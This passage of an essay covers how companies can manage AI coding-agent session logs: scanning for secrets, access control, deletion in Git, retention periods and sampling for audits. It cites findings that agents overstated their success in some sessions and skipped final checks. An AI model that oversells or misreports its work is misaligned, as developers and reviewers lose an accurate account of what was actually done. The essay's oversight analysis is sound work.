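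Searching for secrets the team already knows helps keep them out of the archive. In *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, Willison (2026) describes a tool he wrote because he likes to publish his Claude Code sessions and worries about revealing a key. He gives it his real keys, and it searches the files for them, including forms altered by the file format. This should catch a known key more reliably than searching for a general pattern would, but it can't find a key he has forgotten about or other private information, such as someone's phone number.

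Other tools block a log from being saved or published if it fails a check. *SpecStory Guard* (2026) blocks a commit if the saved conversations appear to contain secrets. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* warns users that logs can include private code, screenshots and personal data, and recommends reviewing the logs. For one agent, Hugging Face also points to a tool that removes known secrets, runs a scanner, has a language model read the result and uploads only the sessions that pass. Several different checks should miss less than a single check would, but they can all miss the same secret, such as a password in an image.

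It is safer to keep real secrets away from the agent in the first place. Ruth's agent can work with a test database and test keys that open nothing valuable. If a real key does get into a log, the company should replace the key even if it deletes the log, so that any remaining copies of the key are useless. Ayrey gives the same advice. Replacement doesn't work for personal data, since the treasurer can't replace his medical history.

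### Who should have access?

Redaction doesn't protect a log from people who are allowed to open it, as Entire's *Security & Privacy* points out about repositories. A company that stores logs separately from its code can give twenty people access to the code and only two access to the conversations. *Using Entire CLI with Public Repositories* (2026), by a developer who had earlier advised against using Entire in public projects, describes keeping the code in a public repository and the sessions in a private one.

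While a pull request is open, the developer who wrote it can decide whether to share the conversation with the reviewer. After the merge, people should need a specific reason to read it, such as an outage or a customer's complaint. The archive should record who opens each log and why, and notify the developer. Investigators have to be able to read a log without the developer's permission, because a developer with something to hide could refuse.

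Managers and researchers can often work from numbers without reading the conversations. Before releasing TraceLab, Zhu and colleagues removed the text of all prompts and the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools. They kept the timings, the amount of text and pseudonyms for the 43 developers. Other researchers can still find, for example, that tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool-call time. They can't tell whether an agent did what the developer had asked. In a small team, pseudonyms and working hours might still be enough to identify people.

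Microsoft researchers published even less. They analysed 13.5 million conversations and, according to Richards and colleagues, released only aggregates, not the logs. This protects individual developers much better, but outsiders can't check the results or use the logs to answer new questions. A company could do the same internally by giving its managers only monthly totals for each team.

### Why deletion is difficult in a version history

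An expiry date works only if the company controls every copy. Git is designed to make copies, and it also holds on to old versions for a while in case somebody deletes one by mistake. Suppose Ruth has committed a log that contains the treasurer's email, then rewrites the history to remove it:

| Copy | How long it can survive |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's own log on her computer | 30 days by default |
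| The old version in her local repository | Two weeks to 90 days under Git's usual settings |
| A colleague's clone | Until the colleague deletes it |
| A dataset somebody has downloaded | Indefinitely |

She can run a command to clear the old version from her own repository sooner, but this doesn't affect anyone else's. If the repository is public, outsiders may also have noticed the change. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports that GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, includes commits that developers tried to delete.

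Hiding a session doesn't necessarily stop others from collecting it either. When Richards and colleagues collected GitHub's public logs, they included tasks that users had archived. Baumann and colleagues removed names and credentials before they released SWE-chat, but the developers' public repositories may still contain the unredacted versions.

A company that needs to delete logs should keep them out of Git, in a store that removes them automatically. If it has to use Git, it can encrypt each log with a separate key and keep the keys elsewhere. Destroying a key makes every encrypted copy of that log unreadable, including those in old clones, but doesn't affect copies that somebody has already decrypted.

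How long to keep logs depends on how long faults take to appear. The city checks the cancellations every January, so if Piet's job went live in February, nobody would notice the problem for eleven months, and a 30-day log would already have been deleted. A simple rule is to keep logs a little longer than the longest interval between regular checks, which here means about 13 months. When a problem comes up, the company can copy the relevant logs into a file for that case and let the others expire.

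### Reading a sample, or waiting for an incident

Keeping every log doesn't mean that anyone has to read them all. A team can read a random sample, to learn how its developers and agents usually work, or open a log only after something has gone wrong. Random sampling is good at finding common problems. If a share *p* of the logs have a certain problem, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is:

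```
chance = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

Khan and K S estimate that 23.4% of the episodes (the work that follows one prompt) in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Baumann and colleagues cite an audit by the research group Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in a much larger share of agents' reports, but they also counted minor overstatements.

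| Number read | Chance of finding a missing check (23.4%) | Chance of finding an oversold success (1.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 17% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 60% |
| 165 | almost 100% | 95% |

A team can learn from ten logs that agents often skip the last check, and can then add an automatic one. Sampling is a poor way to catch individual cases of a rare problem. If the illustrative team has one session for each of its 7,500 pull requests a year, the agent will overstate its success in about 135 sessions, and a sample of 165 sessions will include about three of those.

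An AI system could read all 7,500, but the company should limit what it looks for. The archive makes it equally easy to check whether the agent ran the tests it claimed to have run and to surveil developers by checking which of them ask basic questions.

Opening logs only after an incident intrudes least on developers and takes almost no time, but it works only if the logs are complete and still exist. When the AI evaluator METR (2026) investigated an attack on Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, it found that the transcripts it had received were incomplete. OpenAI still had a fuller set and provided it, which METR believes greatly strengthened its report.

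### A hobby library

Suppose Ruth also maintains a small public code library that calculates handball league tables. She writes it with an agent at weekends, and a few strangers send her changes. She should put the reason for each change in the commit message and ask contributors to do the same and to include their prompts if there were only a few. She shouldn't put session logs in the repository, and she can let the ones on her laptop expire after 30 days.

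As a result, if a user asks next year why the library ranks tied teams by their matches against each other, and the commit message doesn't explain it, she may have to guess. But a wrong table does little harm and she can publish a correction the same evening, whereas she could never recall a leaked key or a friend's address. She can still publish a session that would be useful to other programmers, after scanning it and reading it through.

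The decision would be different for a library that handled logins for thousands of companies, even if one person wrote it in her spare time. It depends on how much damage a fault could do and how long it could go unnoticed.

### A payment system

Now suppose Ruth's company lets clubs pay for their halls by card and refunds them when they cancel. A mistake in a refund may go unnoticed until the accountants check the year's books, perhaps 15 months after the change that caused it. The company may then need to know whether a person chose the wrong rule, whether the agent misread the right one, and whether the agent touched any real payments while testing. A commit message could settle at most the question about the rule, so it makes sense to keep the full log here.

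| Record | How long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for decisions, in the code and commit messages | As long as the code | Everyone on the team |
| Full session logs for payment code, redacted and encrypted | 18 months | Two named investigators, with a stated reason |
| Logs copied for an incident | Until the case is closed | The people working on the case |
| Monthly totals for each team | Two years | Managers |

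The company should keep these logs outside the code repository and give the agents only test cards. One of the investigators can read 15 randomly chosen sessions a month, with the developers' names removed. That is 180 sessions a year, which gives a 96% chance of finding a problem that affects 1.8% of sessions.

The archive will still attract thieves because it describes in detail how the payment system works and where it has failed. The company therefore has good reason to limit it to sessions that changed payment code and to let the logs about button colours expire after a month. But that limit could exclude sessions like Piet's calendar job, which looked like a change to speed up a page but deleted records that the city relied on. The company should therefore also keep the log of any session that changes how the program stores or deletes data.
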